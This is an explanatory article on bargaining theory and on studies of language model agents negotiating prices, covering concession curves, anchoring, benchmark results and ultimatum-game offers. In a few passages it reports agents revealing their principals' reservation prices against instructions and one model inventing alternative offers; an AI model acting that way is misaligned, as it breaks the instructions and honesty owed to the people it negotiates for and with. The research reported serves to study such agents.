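# How language model agents bargain in multi-round negotiations, and whether they act like patient negotiators

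## What does bargaining theory expect of a patient negotiator?

Bargaining is how two parties who could both gain from a deal settle its terms. Neither can dictate a price, so they exchange offers until one side accepts or walks away. People bargain over wages, houses, court settlements and arms treaties. Since 2023, researchers have also studied bargaining by language model agents. These programs use the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to read the other side's messages and write offers. Such an agent may negotiate for a person or firm, its *principal*, whose money then depends on how readily the agent concedes.

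Economists have an exact account of how much a negotiator gains from being able to wait. In their best-known model of bargaining, the more patient side gets the larger share, even though the two sides agree immediately. Researchers now compare language models' offers and settlements with that result.

### One sale, in the terms of the theory

Suppose a seller would take no less than 200 dollars for a used bicycle, and a buyer would pay no more than 300. These figures are their *reservation prices*, the worst price each would accept. The prices from 200 to 300 form the *bargaining range*, which papers on language models often call the ZOPA, for "zone of possible agreement". The gap of 100 dollars is the *surplus*, the total gain from a deal. Every price in the range gives the same surplus but divides it differently. At 240, the seller gains 40 and the buyer gains 60.

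Under *alternating offers*, the parties take turns proposing a price, and each can accept the other's proposal or refuse it and make a counteroffer. Waiting makes a deal less valuable, perhaps because the buyer needs the bicycle for work or the seller is about to move house. Economists represent this with a *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 by which a party multiplies a gain for each round it must wait. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gain of 60 is worth 54 if it comes one round late and 48.60 if two rounds late. A more patient party has a discount factor closer to 1.

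### What waiting is worth

In a one-round game, the seller names a price and the buyer accepts or rejects it. A buyer who cares only about money accepts any price up to 300, since rejecting brings nothing, so the seller asks for 300 and keeps the whole surplus of 100. If there is a second round in which the buyer proposes, the buyer can reject the first offer and take all 100 in the last round, which is worth 90 today at a discount factor of 0.9. The seller therefore has to offer the buyer 90 at once and keeps 10. Without discounting, the buyer would get everything. Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Lecture G-08*, prove more generally that with a fixed number of rounds and no discounting, whoever makes the last proposal gets the whole surplus.

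Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, studied a game with no last round. The parties can keep refusing forever, and only what they lose by delaying pushes them to agree. He looked for a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing its own move at any point, including points that play never reaches. This condition rules out empty threats. For example, a seller may say that 290 is final, but the buyer has no reason to believe it if the seller would prefer to take 250 when the time came.

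The derivation in Osborne's *ECO2030* lecture (2018) uses two equations. The surplus is set to 1. S is the share the seller keeps when proposing, and B is the share the buyer keeps when proposing. The seller's discount factor is d1 and the buyer's is d2.

- A buyer who refuses the seller's offer will propose next round and keep B, which is worth d2 × B now. The seller has to offer that much and has no reason to offer more, so 1 − S = d2 × B.
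- A seller who refuses the buyer's offer will propose next round and keep S, worth d1 × S now. So 1 − B = d1 × S.

Replace B in the first equation by 1 − d1 × S, collect the terms in S, and the first proposer's share is

**S = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2)**

Each proposer offers the other exactly what waiting is worth to them, and the other, who can gain nothing by refusing, accepts.

Osborne and Rubinstein show that no other split is possible in equilibrium by finding upper and lower bounds on the seller's share. Let M be the most the seller could get in any equilibrium of the game in which the seller proposes first, and m the least the buyer could get in any equilibrium of the game in which the buyer proposes first. The seller accepts anything above d1 × M, so m is at least 1 − d1 × M. The buyer can always refuse and wait, so M is at most 1 − d2 × m. Together, these inequalities imply that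 M is at most (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2). The same reasoning shows that the least the seller could get when proposing first is at least this number.

Three cases show how strongly the formula responds to patience. In each, the seller of the bicycle proposes first.

| Seller's discount factor | Buyer's discount factor | Seller's share of 100 | Buyer's share of 100 | Price of the bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
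| 0.9 | 0.9 | 52.6 | 47.4 | about 253 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 93.8 | 6.2 | about 294 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 15.6 | 84.4 | about 216 |

In the top row, a buyer who refuses 47.4 can propose next round and keep 52.6, but that is worth 0.9 × 52.6 = 47.4 now, so refusing gains nothing. In the bottom row, the impatient seller has the advantage of making the first offer but still gets less than a sixth of the surplus.

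Rubinstein also solved a version in which each party loses a fixed sum, rather than a percentage, for every round of delay. In that version, a first proposer whose cost per round is even slightly lower than the other party's takes everything. The right to make offers also matters, because a patient party's power in Rubinstein's game comes from being able to refuse an offer and then propose its own terms. Osborne and Rubinstein show that if only the seller may propose, the seller gets the whole surplus, however impatient the seller is.

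### Four predictions that an experiment can check

When both sides know the surplus and both discount factors, one side opens with an offer that the other accepts immediately. Both know that the same deal would be worth less to each of them in round five than in round one.

The more patient side gets more of the surplus. If one party's discount factor is fixed, the other party's share rises with its own discount factor and approaches the whole surplus as that factor approaches 1.

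*The first proposer has an advantage, which is small when both parties are patient.* With equal discount factors d, the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + d), which is always above one half. The first proposer gets 52.6% when both discount factors are 0.9. When both are 0.4, the share rises to 71.4%, because an impatient responder will give up a good deal to avoid a round of delay.

*Two very patient parties split almost evenly only if they are equally patient.* If both have a discount factor of 0.99, the first proposer gets 50.3%. If the first proposer's is 0.99 and the other party's is 0.98, the first proposer gets 67.1%, even though both would seem patient to an onlooker. When both discount factors are close to 1, the split depends on the ratio between the parties' losses from delay, and here the other party loses 2% a round, twice the first proposer's 1%.

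### When each side hides its price

Real negotiators seldom know each other's reservation prices, and this changes the first prediction most. Suppose the seller does not know whether the buyer's limit is 300 or 220. Either buyer will claim that it is 220, so the seller learns little from the claim. A refusal is more informative, because a buyer with a higher limit loses more by waiting. At a price of 210, the buyer with a limit of 300 would gain 90 and the buyer with a limit of 220 would gain 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting one round for that price loses the first buyer 9 and the second only 1. A refusal is therefore some evidence of a low limit, which gives the seller a reason to lower the price. Economists expect the seller's offers to fall and the buyer's to rise over several rounds, with the buyers who have the most to gain settling early.

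Delay can also be a *war of attrition*, in which both sides stick to their demands even though waiting hurts them both, each hoping that the other will give in first. How long it lasts depends on how long each believes the other can hold out.

Some deals that would benefit both sides will also fail. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both reservation prices are private and a gain from trade is uncertain, no procedure can secure every worthwhile deal if the parties take part voluntarily and without a subsidy. So a long or failed negotiation doesn't prove that anyone bargained badly. To test for immediate agreement, an experimenter has to give both sides complete information.

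### What people do

Laboratory experiments on alternating offers began soon after Rubinstein's paper. In most of them, two people divide a sum of money that shrinks after every refusal, which represents the loss from delay. Two early rival hypotheses were that people would play the equilibrium and that they would split the money in half.

The first results suggested that people bargain strategically. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton ran a two-round game in 1985 and rejected the hypothesis of equal division. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Theory of Bargaining*, by Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel, reports the same result for two rounds, but Rubinstein's theory also failed in their longer games. In 1989, Ochs and Roth varied the discount factors and the number of rounds to see whether outcomes at least moved in the predicted direction. *Gaming with Fairness*, Zwick and Mak's survey of these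 experiments, reports that they did not do so reliably. Players also made many counteroffers that would earn them less than the offer they had just refused. Someone might refuse 30 dollars out of 100, then demand 60% of a sum that had shrunk to 40, which is 24 dollars. People who do that give up money to reject an offer they think unfair.

The result that fits the theory worst concerns patience. Weg and colleagues (1990) had subjects divide 60 Israeli shekels with no fixed last round, under discount factors close to those in the table above. The theory predicted that the first proposer would get 91% of the money with a discount factor of 0.9 against the other side's 0.5. It predicted 60% when both had 0.67, and 18% when the first proposer had 0.5 and the other side 0.9. The average final offers to the first proposer were in the reverse order, and remained so as subjects gained experience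 with the game. Zwick and Mak report that a model of equal money payoffs fitted much better. Equal payoffs can produce this reversal because, after one refusal, a party with a discount factor of 0.5 needs 64% of the nominal sum to take home as much as a party with 0.9. These subjects seem to have compensated the less patient party for its disadvantage instead of exploiting it as the theory predicts.

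Yet people do exploit some advantages. When Rapoport and colleagues (1990) charged one side a fixed fee of 0.1 shekels per round and the other 2.5, the side with the lower fee came to take nearly everything, as Rubinstein's fixed-cost version predicts. Weg and Zwick later let players in such a game quit with nothing. A rational player would never quit, so the option should have changed nothing. Players with the higher fee quit in only 4 of 108 games. Still, by the third time they played, the top quarter of opening demands from first proposers with the lower fee started at 14 dollars out of 20 when the other side could quit, compared with 18 dollars when it could not.

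Zwick and Mak conclude that settlements usually fall between the equilibrium and an equal split, and that where they fall depends on how well the weaker side can resist. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave the two players unequal discount factors, found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome. A language model that settled between the equilibrium and an equal split would therefore be reaching settlements similar to those people reach.

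Laboratory experiments use small sums, and their subjects are often new to the game. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) instead studied more than 25 million eBay negotiations from 2012 and 2013. These used the site's "Best Offer" feature, which lets a buyer answer a listed price with an offer and lets each side make up to three offers in turn. The study identified patient buyers by the postage they chose after the price was settled, on the reasoning that someone who takes the slowest option would rather wait than pay. For used goods, patient buyers paid less than other buyers by 7.2 percentage points of the item's usual price, or 5.7 points after adjusting for both sides' experience. For new goods, where everyone can look up the going rate, the study found no significant difference.

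That is the best field evidence that patient buyers get lower prices, but it is modest. Postage choice accounts for about 0.05% of the variation in used-goods prices. Postage choice may also reflect thrift, since a buyer who hates spending money might choose cheap postage and haggle hard without being any more patient. The effect is in the direction that Rubinstein's theory predicts, unlike the behavior of Weg's subjects.

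The eBay records also bear on the other predictions. In the 2020 published version of *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, one third of the negotiations end in immediate agreement and most of the rest end in delay or no deal, much as one would expect when limits are private. Freyberger and Larsen later used eBay's offer-by-offer data in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?* to put bounds on how much buyers and sellers valued the goods, and therefore on how often bargaining breaks down when both could have gained.

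A *concession* is a move from one's own last offer towards the other side's position. In negotiations where the seller accepted the buyer's second offer, the typical listing was about 120 dollars and the buyer opened at about 75, then the seller conceded about 13 and the buyer about 12. Where the seller refused that offer, the seller had conceded under 6 dollars on average and the buyer over 14. Buyers and sellers also often proposed the midpoint between the two latest offers. These proposals were accepted 5 to 10 percentage points more often than their generosity alone would explain. People sometimes accepted the midpoint more readily than an offer slightly better for them, which no standard theory explains. The midpoint differs from an even split of the surplus, which the parties could not have calculated.

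### How a language model enters the game

Researchers put a model into such a game by writing it a *prompt*, a text that it reads before the bargaining starts. *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) is an early example, with Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra on both sides. Each agent's prompt states its role, its goal (the highest price for the seller, the lowest for the buyer) and the worst price it may accept, which the other agent does not see. Deng and colleagues had to repeat that this limit was absolute, because in earlier trials the agents tended to compromise on it or treat it as a target. Before each move, the agent writes a strategy, which the software removes, and then a message in a fixed form: an offer, an acceptance, a refusal, a counteroffer or an end to the conversation. In one run, the seller wrote in its hidden strategy that it would start high to set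 the tone, and the buyer saw only an offer of 2,000 dollars for an item that had cost the seller 1,000.

An experimenter can also set an agent's patience through the prompt. A model loses nothing by waiting, so to make it impatient, the experimenter must either give it a discount factor or describe its situation in words. Deng and colleagues used descriptions such as "You are a busy agent, and you want to close the deal quickly", then worked out which discount factor would explain the prices. The patience set by the prompt, or *prompted patience*, may not match what the principal actually loses by waiting, and models respond to it only partly.

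In free conversation, "I was thinking of around 250" might be an offer or small talk. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) therefore have agents chat through one software command and make binding offers through another, so that a program can log every price without guessing. Each agent knows its own reservation price, the item's description and past prices, and everything both sides have said and offered. In some scenarios the buyer's reservation price is below the seller's, and the right result is no deal. They score an agent on whether it respects its reservation price, how often it closes a deal when one is possible, and its share of the surplus.

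Most experiments also need a limit on the number of rounds, if only to control costs. A limit that both sides know changes the benchmark. With full information and discount factors of 0.9 each, the first proposer gets 52.6 in Rubinstein's endless game. Working backwards from a last round, as in the two-round bicycle sale, gives the first proposer 34.3 with a limit of ten offers and 69.1 with a limit of eleven, because with eleven the first proposer also makes the last offer. Comparing agents with the simple formula is sound only if they do not know when the game will stop, or if the limit is so distant that it hardly matters.

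The choice of opponent determines what an experiment can show. In *self-play*, as in Deng's study, two copies of one model bargain with each other, and whatever one copy loses on price the other gains. This setup can compare buyers with sellers, or busy agents with patient ones, but it cannot show that a model is a weak bargainer. *Cross-play* sets different models against each other. Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations in which five models each met every model as buyer and as seller, so a weak bargainer's losses appeared as gains for other models. A human opponent may reject a profitable offer because it seems insulting, or accept the midpoint over a slightly better deal.

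## How do language models open, and how quickly do they give ground?

A final price does not show how an agent reached it. A seller who gets 250 dollars for a bicycle may have opened at 300 and come down in every round, or opened at 255 and hardly moved. To tell these cases apart, researchers plot each side's offers against time and fit a curve to them.

### How to measure a concession path

Faratin, Sierra and Jennings proposed a widely used curve in 1998, for software agents that bargain without human help. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, print it as

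**p(t) = p_min + (p_max − p_min) × t^(1/e)**

For a buyer, p_min is the opening offer, p_max is the most the buyer will pay, and t is the share of the available time that has passed, from 0 to 1. The exponent e sets the timing of the buyer's concessions. When e is 1, the buyer raises the offer by the same amount in every round.

Suppose the bicycle's buyer opens at 200, has a limit of 300, and has used a quarter of the time. With e = 0.5, the last term is 0.25 squared, or 0.0625, so the buyer has moved about 6% of the way to the limit and offers 206. With e = 2, the last term is the square root of 0.25, or 0.5, and the buyer offers 250. The higher e is, the earlier the buyer concedes. Shah and colleagues reverse the labels, calling values of e below 1 "conceder" and values above 1 "boulware", the field's word for someone who holds out until late. The mistake does not affect their results,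 because they go on to use a different curve.

Their objection to the older curve is that it can only speed up or only slow down, whereas a real negotiator may hold firm, give way, and then hold firm again. They replace it with

**y(x) = d + b × tanh(a × x − c)**

where x is the round and y the offer. The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1, so the offers move from one plateau to another, with d halfway between them and b as half the distance. The number a sets how abruptly the offers move, and c helps to set when. Shah and colleagues fit one curve to the buyer's offers and another to the seller's, and derive two measures from them.

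*Burstiness* is a × b, the size of the concession per round where the curve is steepest. Shah and colleagues rescale a and b to lie between 0 and 1 across all the negotiations in the study before multiplying them, so a burstiness of 0.5 is not a dollar amount.

The *Concession-Rigidity Index*, or CRI, is 1 − 1.32 / (|a| × T), where T is the number of rounds. The term 1.32 / |a| is the number of rounds between the curve's two sharpest bends, and the negotiator makes about 58% of its total movement in that stretch. In a six-round negotiation with a = 1, the stretch lasts 1.32 rounds and the CRI is 0.78, which means the negotiator moves in one short burst and stands still before and after it. With a = 0.25, the stretch lasts 5.28 rounds and the CRI is 0.12, which means the negotiator moves steadily throughout.

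Neither measure shows whether a negotiator concedes early. A seller who makes all its concessions in round two can have the same CRI as one who does so in round five, and Shah and colleagues do not report when the burst happens. Their negotiations also last only five or six turns, so each four-parameter curve is fitted to very few offers and is weaker evidence than the settlement prices.

### Sellers that fall to their limit

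Shah and colleagues used a house sale that an earlier research team had already run with people. Both sides know the asking price of 240,000 dollars, the features of the house and what similar houses nearby have sold for. Only the seller knows that the seller will take 225,000, and only the buyer knows that the buyer will pay 235,000. The surplus is therefore 10,000 dollars, and its midpoint is at 230,000. Shah and colleagues ran 100 self-play negotiations with each of four small OpenAI models, released in 2024 and 2025. These are the results when the two sides could talk freely, with prices in thousands of dollars:

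| Negotiators | Median price | Center of buyer's offers | Center of seller's offers | Buyer's CRI | Seller's CRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 230.0 | 230.5 | 229.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 228.5 | 225.0 | 227.5 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 225.0 | 226.5 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 228.0 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 227.0 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

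At the median price, people split the surplus evenly, while the models gave the buyer between 65% and 100% of it. No median price moved by more than 500 dollars when the two sides could exchange only numbers, so persuasion in the chat can't be the main cause of the models' uneven splits.

The columns headed "center" hold the value d, which Shah and colleagues call the anchor and describe once as the middle of the curve and once as the opening offer. It cannot be the opening offer in the human data, because buyers would then have opened at 230,500 and sellers at 229,500, leaving nothing to bargain over. The figures therefore show that people's offers gathered around the midpoint, not that people opened there. The difference matters less for the model buyers, because a buyer whose offers center on 225,000 and who then pays 225,000 has hardly moved.

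Shah and colleagues interpret the GPT-4.1-mini buyer's flat offers as over-compliance. That is hard to accept, since the buyer took the whole surplus and the seller, a copy of the same model, made the concessions. They also found that model sellers often revealed their reservation price early, against instructions. A buyer who knows that the seller will take 225,000 has little reason to offer more.

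Another reason to be careful about the buyers is that they may have been told what price to aim for. The study prints its buyer prompts only for a follow-up experiment, and these give the buyer a "target price" of 225,000 dollars. If the main prompts did too, the buyers that stuck to 225,000 were following instructions, and their behavior is weak evidence of how a model opens without a target. The printed seller prompts give 225,000 only as a minimum, so the sellers' fall to that price looks more like a tendency of the models.

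The follow-up varied each side's alternatives and time pressure over six scenarios. A weak seller, for instance, wants to sell "come what may" in a recession, while a strong one has other interested buyers and no hurry. The models took little notice:

- GPT-4.1-nano settled at 235,000 in five of the six scenarios.
- GPT-4o-mini settled at 225,000 in all six.
- GPT-4.1-mini settled at 232,500 whether the seller was strong or weak.
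- o4-mini sold for 226,300 when the seller was strong and for 235,000 when the seller was desperate, which is the wrong way round.

Removing the description of the house had a larger effect on GPT-4.1-mini than any change in bargaining position. Its settlements had ranged from 230,000 to 233,800, and they fell to exactly 225,000 in every scenario. The description may have raised the settlements by mentioning a house of nearly the same size that had sold for 233,600, although GPT-4.1-mini also settled at 225,000 in the main experiment, which supplied recent sales. Small changes in the prompt seem to move these models' settlements from one end of the range to the other.

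Shah and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 label the tactics in each turn, and checked a sample against human judgments. GPT-4.1-nano's most common tactic was anchoring followed by gradual concession, at 50%, compared with 18% for people. People relied most on listening and asking questions, at 30%, which no model used as much as 5% of the time. o4-mini invented an alternative offer in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for people. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but four small models from one company are weak evidence for that.

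### First offers as anchors

*Anchoring* is the pull of an early number on the final price. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) tested it with AgoraBench, a set of simulated markets in which a buyer agent and a seller agent haggle over goods such as cameras, wine and drones. Some markets add a complication, such as a monopoly, payment by installments or a seller with a bad reputation. In each turn, an agent writes a private thought, a message to the other side and an action with a price.

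In the anchoring test, the seller of a camera opened at either 550 or 520 dollars, and the buyers were three Google models from 2023 and 2024. The lower opening reduced the average final price by 12.50 dollars for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 14.80 for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 5.40 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. For the two Pro models, the final price therefore fell by between 40% and 50% of the 30-dollar difference in opening price.

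Going first helps a buyer only if it opens low. In a third version, the buyer named the first price. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Pro then paid their lowest average prices in the test, 422.60 and 434.70, but Gemini 1.5 Flash paid its highest, 485.60.

Oh and colleagues treat anchoring as a cognitive bias. It would be one in Rubinstein's game with full information, where the other side would learn nothing from an excessive demand and would refuse it. But these buyers did not know what the camera had cost the seller. A lower asking price is some evidence of a lower cost, so part of the anchoring effect may be sensible inference.

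In one AgoraBench transcript, a buyer reverses its own offers. The seller, Gemini 1.5 Pro, will sell a camera for anything above 400 dollars, and the buyer, GPT-4o-mini, has a budget of 500. The seller asks for 550 and the buyer offers 480. When the seller drops to 515, the buyer lowers its offer to 475, and when the seller drops to 500, the buyer lowers it again to 450. The seller refuses, the buyer returns to 480, and the seller accepts. Oh and colleagues call this unstable anchoring and note that people's offers normally move towards a settlement. The reversals cost this buyer nothing, because it paid what it had first offered. Its expensive move was that first offer, which gave the seller 80 of the 100 dollars of surplus. The seller also benefited from its own mistake when it refused 450 as below its cost, which was 400.

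### What a fixed schedule earns

Oh and colleagues score buyers with a measure they call MERIT, which adds up three parts:

- the buyer's share of the surplus, with a weight of 1.01;
- how far the price fell from the seller's first demand, as a fraction of the distance from that demand to the seller's cost, with a weight of 0.88;
- how closely the item matches what the buyer wanted, with a weight of 1.10.

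MERIT's weights were chosen so that the score would predict which of two negotiations people preferred. The maximum score is 3, and a failed negotiation scores 0. For the camera at 480, the buyer's share is 0.2, the fall in price is 70 out of 150, and the match is perfect, so the score is 0.20 + 0.41 + 1.10, or about 1.72. A buyer who paid the full budget of 500 would still score 1.40. MERIT therefore rewards reaching a deal far more than holding out for a good one, and the money buyers saved is a better guide to how quickly they gave ground.

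The study reports that saving for three models from late 2025, each buying single products from a DeepSeek-V3.2 seller under three conditions. In the first, the model chose its own offers. In the second, a formula raised the offer in equal steps from 50% to 100% of the budget. In the third, the prompt explained the MERIT score and told the model to estimate the seller's cost and push the price down without losing the deal. The table gives the average saving below budget in dollars per attempt, counting failed attempts as zero. The brackets show the share of attempts that ended in a deal.

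| Buyer | Own offers | Fixed schedule | MERIT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22.5 (99.6%) | 25.1 (50.4%) | 30.7 (99.1%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14.4 (100%) | 6.3 (12.2%) | 24.1 (99.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.1 (99.8%) | 40.6 (67.1%) | 19.6 (99.8%) |

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own prices, it almost always reached a deal but saved almost nothing. It saved more than six times as much when a simple formula set the prices, although it then lost a third of the deals. This is strong evidence that it had been conceding too quickly. The same formula barely helped GPT-5.1 and hurt DeepSeek-V3.2, whose seller usually broke off the talks, so conceding slowly on a fixed schedule doesn't help every model.

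The MERIT prompt improved on the models' own offers in all three cases and lost almost no deals. Much of the gain seems to come from thinking about the other side's limit. In an earlier test with GPT-4o, the buyer mentioned the seller's costs, profits or likely next move in 1 of 48 sentences of its private thoughts without the prompt, and in 21 of 82 with it. A shorter prompt that only asked the buyer to consider the seller's lowest price, flexibility and likely reaction raised GPT-4o's score from 1.12 to 1.64, compared with 1.61 for the full MERIT prompt.

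### Five bargaining styles

When one model bargains with another, a low price may be due to the buyer's skill or the seller's weakness. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, avoid this ambiguity by having every model bargain with the same computer program. In their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, the program has a hidden reservation price, a level of urgency and a temperament. GPT-5.2 puts the program's decisions into words but cannot change them. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models, most among the strongest available in spring 2026, each on the same 1,800 negotiations. In a third of these, no price was acceptable to both sides.

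The program moves towards its limit even if the agent concedes nothing. With average urgency and a neutral temperament, each counteroffer closes about 26% of the remaining distance, so a seller that starts 30 above its limit makes its next three offers at about 22, 16 and 12 above it. The program concedes more slowly when the agent has just made large concessions, and it never walks away from an offer within its limit. The benchmark does not discount the agent's gains, so the agent loses nothing by waiting until the last round is near. A patient negotiator should therefore do well against this program.

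Zhang and colleagues sort the models into five styles. In the table, the share of surplus covers only deals the model closed, and the last column gives the percentage of possible deals it closed.

| Style | Models | Share of surplus | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor and hold | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.1 | 64–72% | 95–99.7% |
| Balanced | Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 | 61–64% | 97–99.8% |
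| Anchor and concede | Grok 4.20, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 52–61% | 99–99.9% |
| Accepter | GPT-5.4 | 54% | 99% |
| Refuser | GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 52% |

The boundaries between styles are somewhat arbitrary. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B took the same share, 64.1%, but fall under different styles. GPT-5.4, the "accepter", closed 32% of its deals by taking the program's offer, only slightly more than Kimi K2.6 at 30%. But the models do differ, and none changed style when Zhang and colleagues varied the program's behavior.

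Models that held out longer generally got more of the surplus. As a seller making the first offer, Doubao closed in 2.1 rounds on average and got 55%. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 4.4 rounds and GLM-5.1 averaged 5.0, and each got at least 75%.

The number of concessions can mislead. In one transcript, Gemma is a seller with a limit of 43.6 and the buyer's limit is 72.7, so the surplus is 29.1. Gemma opens at 75, above the buyer's limit, which leaves room to drop to 68 in the next round. The buyer agrees, and Gemma gains 24.4, or 84% of the surplus, after two rounds and one large concession. In a similar sale with limits of 49.6 and 82.6, Claude Opus 4.6 asks for 88, then 83, and later 79, and gets 89% of the surplus.

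In the transcript meant to illustrate the accepter, GPT-5.4 captures the whole surplus. It sells with a limit of 17.8 to a buyer with a limit of 29.7. It opens at 55, comes down in small steps to 34.9, and then accepts the buyer's offer of 29.72. Zhang and colleagues report its share of the surplus as about 0, but it gained 11.92 out of 11.9, which is all of it, allowing for rounding. Its concessions gave nothing away, because even 34.9 was above the buyer's limit. The transcript is therefore not evidence that GPT-5.4 bargains weakly, although its average share of 54% across all its deals is one of the lowest among the 2026 models.

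The programs' wording also affected how much the models conceded. All 13 models took a share 1 to 7 percentage points smaller from programs whose tone revealed their temperament than from programs that kept a neutral tone. When Zhang and colleagues removed the program's messages, leaving only its prices, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 each gained about 4 points in the deals they closed, even though the messages had contained useful information about the other side.

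### Is early concession a general habit?

Conceding is consistent with theory when each side hides its reservation price, but a patient negotiator would not concede quickly when there is no penalty for waiting. The sellers in Shah's study did concede quickly, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 in AgoraBench and Doubao in TERMS-Bench. GLM-5.1 and the two Claude Opus models did it much less. Even so, Zhang and colleagues calculate that Claude Opus 4.6 earned only 76% of what the best possible strategy against their program would have earned, and GPT-5.4 only 59%.

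Conceding very slowly does not close that gap. Zhang and colleagues tested a simple rule that gave up 1% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer. It ended nearly all its deals by accepting the program's price, and took 30% of the surplus in them. A rule that gave up 30% each time took 39%. The strongest models beat both because they opened high and then named a price just inside the other side's limit, which takes judgment about that limit as well as patience.

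Whether a model buys or sells also matters, but studies differ on which role does better. The sellers in Shah's self-play gave away most or all of the surplus. In TERMS-Bench, 12 of the 13 models took a larger share as sellers than as buyers, by as much as 14 points for Claude Opus 4.7. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, whose sellers also fell to their limit in the house sale. Some of the other models lost deals by holding firm as sellers. GLM-5.1, for example, reached every possible deal as a buyer but only 90% as a seller. Zhang and colleagues cannot tell whether the models have learned that sellers ask for a lot or whether the benchmark's price limits leave sellers more room to open high.

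## Do they settle on even splits, and what does an even split show about patience?

If two agents agree on 250 dollars for the bicycle, halfway between the seller's limit of 200 and the buyer's limit of 300, they may both have a habit of dividing things equally, or they may both be very patient. In Rubinstein's game, if each has a discount factor of 0.99 and the seller proposes first, the price is 250.25. Agents that quote whole dollars would settle on 250 in either case, so the price alone doesn't favor either explanation. The same is true of the midpoint settlement that people reached in Shah and colleagues' house sale.

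Agents can also reach an even split for reasons other than patience. Bergemann and colleagues note that John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution, which does not involve patience, predicts an equal division of the surplus when a failed deal would leave both sides in the same position. Two copies of one model may meet near the middle because they concede at the same rate. Equal division can also be a shortcut. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), agents with different needs shared resources, and almost half of the equal splits came in rounds with a suboptimal outcome.

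An experimenter can separate patience from fairness by changing something that affects only one of them. If the buyer's discount factor falls from 0.99 to 0.98, Rubinstein's price rises to about 267, while two agents that split evenly out of fairness stay at 250. The experimenter can also allow only one offer. Patience then has no effect because there is no later round to wait for, so any even split must have another cause.

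### Dividing money when nobody can wait

The one-offer version is the *ultimatum game*, in which a proposer divides a sum of money and both players get nothing if the responder refuses. In theory, the proposer gets practically everything, as in the one-round bicycle sale. But human proposers offer slightly more than 40% on average, and their most common offer is half.

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, gave the game to six models released between 2023 and 2025, with sums of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 dollars. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was either a person or another AI. Araujo and Uhlig asked each question 50 times and, in separate trials, asked for the lowest share the model would accept as responder.

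| Model | Average share offered | Average minimum accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Only GPT-5 mini came close to the theoretical prediction. Mistral 7B and the small Llama gave away more than half, which fits neither self-interest nor a norm of equal shares.

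Llama 3.3 70B's average of 44%, which resembles human offers, combines very different answers. According to the regression that Araujo and Uhlig fitted to its answers, with 10 dollars at stake it gave another AI almost everything when it played for itself. When it advised a person, it recommended offering about 10% to an AI and 25% to another person. Negotiating for a principal is closer to advising a person, so the average is a poor guide to how the model would behave in that role.

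The size of the sum also mattered. When DeepSeek's model played for itself against another AI, its fitted offer fell from 54% of 10 dollars to 6% of 10,000 dollars. Gemma's fell from 50% to 5%. Neither a norm of equal shares nor Rubinstein's formula would explain these drops, because both give the same percentage at any stake. Against a person, DeepSeek's model offered half at every stake. Someone who tested these two models only with 10 dollars and an AI opponent would have concluded that they split evenly.

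Araujo and Uhlig also asked the models for their reasons, and many of the explanations for generous offers were about avoiding rejection. Mistral 7B, for instance, advised a person to keep $1 and offer $9 to make a deal more likely. Some answers misapplied game theory, appealing to "tit-for-tat" in a single-round game. Araujo and Uhlig warn that the written reasons may not be what produced the offers, but avoiding rejection would explain offers above 50% better than fairness does.

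Fear of refusal makes sense when the other player is a person. Even a selfish player should offer 40% if they expect people to refuse less. GPT-5 mini's advice for a person facing another person was to offer about 3%. If people refuse anything below 25%, as Araujo and Uhlig assume, that advice would usually earn nothing. The fear is less sensible when the responder is a copy of the same model. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, offered 44% on average but would have accepted 10%.

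Araujo and Uhlig calculate that all six models gave up a large part of what the proposer could have earned. Their measure counts an offer below the responder's assumed minimum as a total loss, so a stingy model can score as badly as a generous one. The measure shows that the models judged their offers poorly, but the table is better evidence of generosity.

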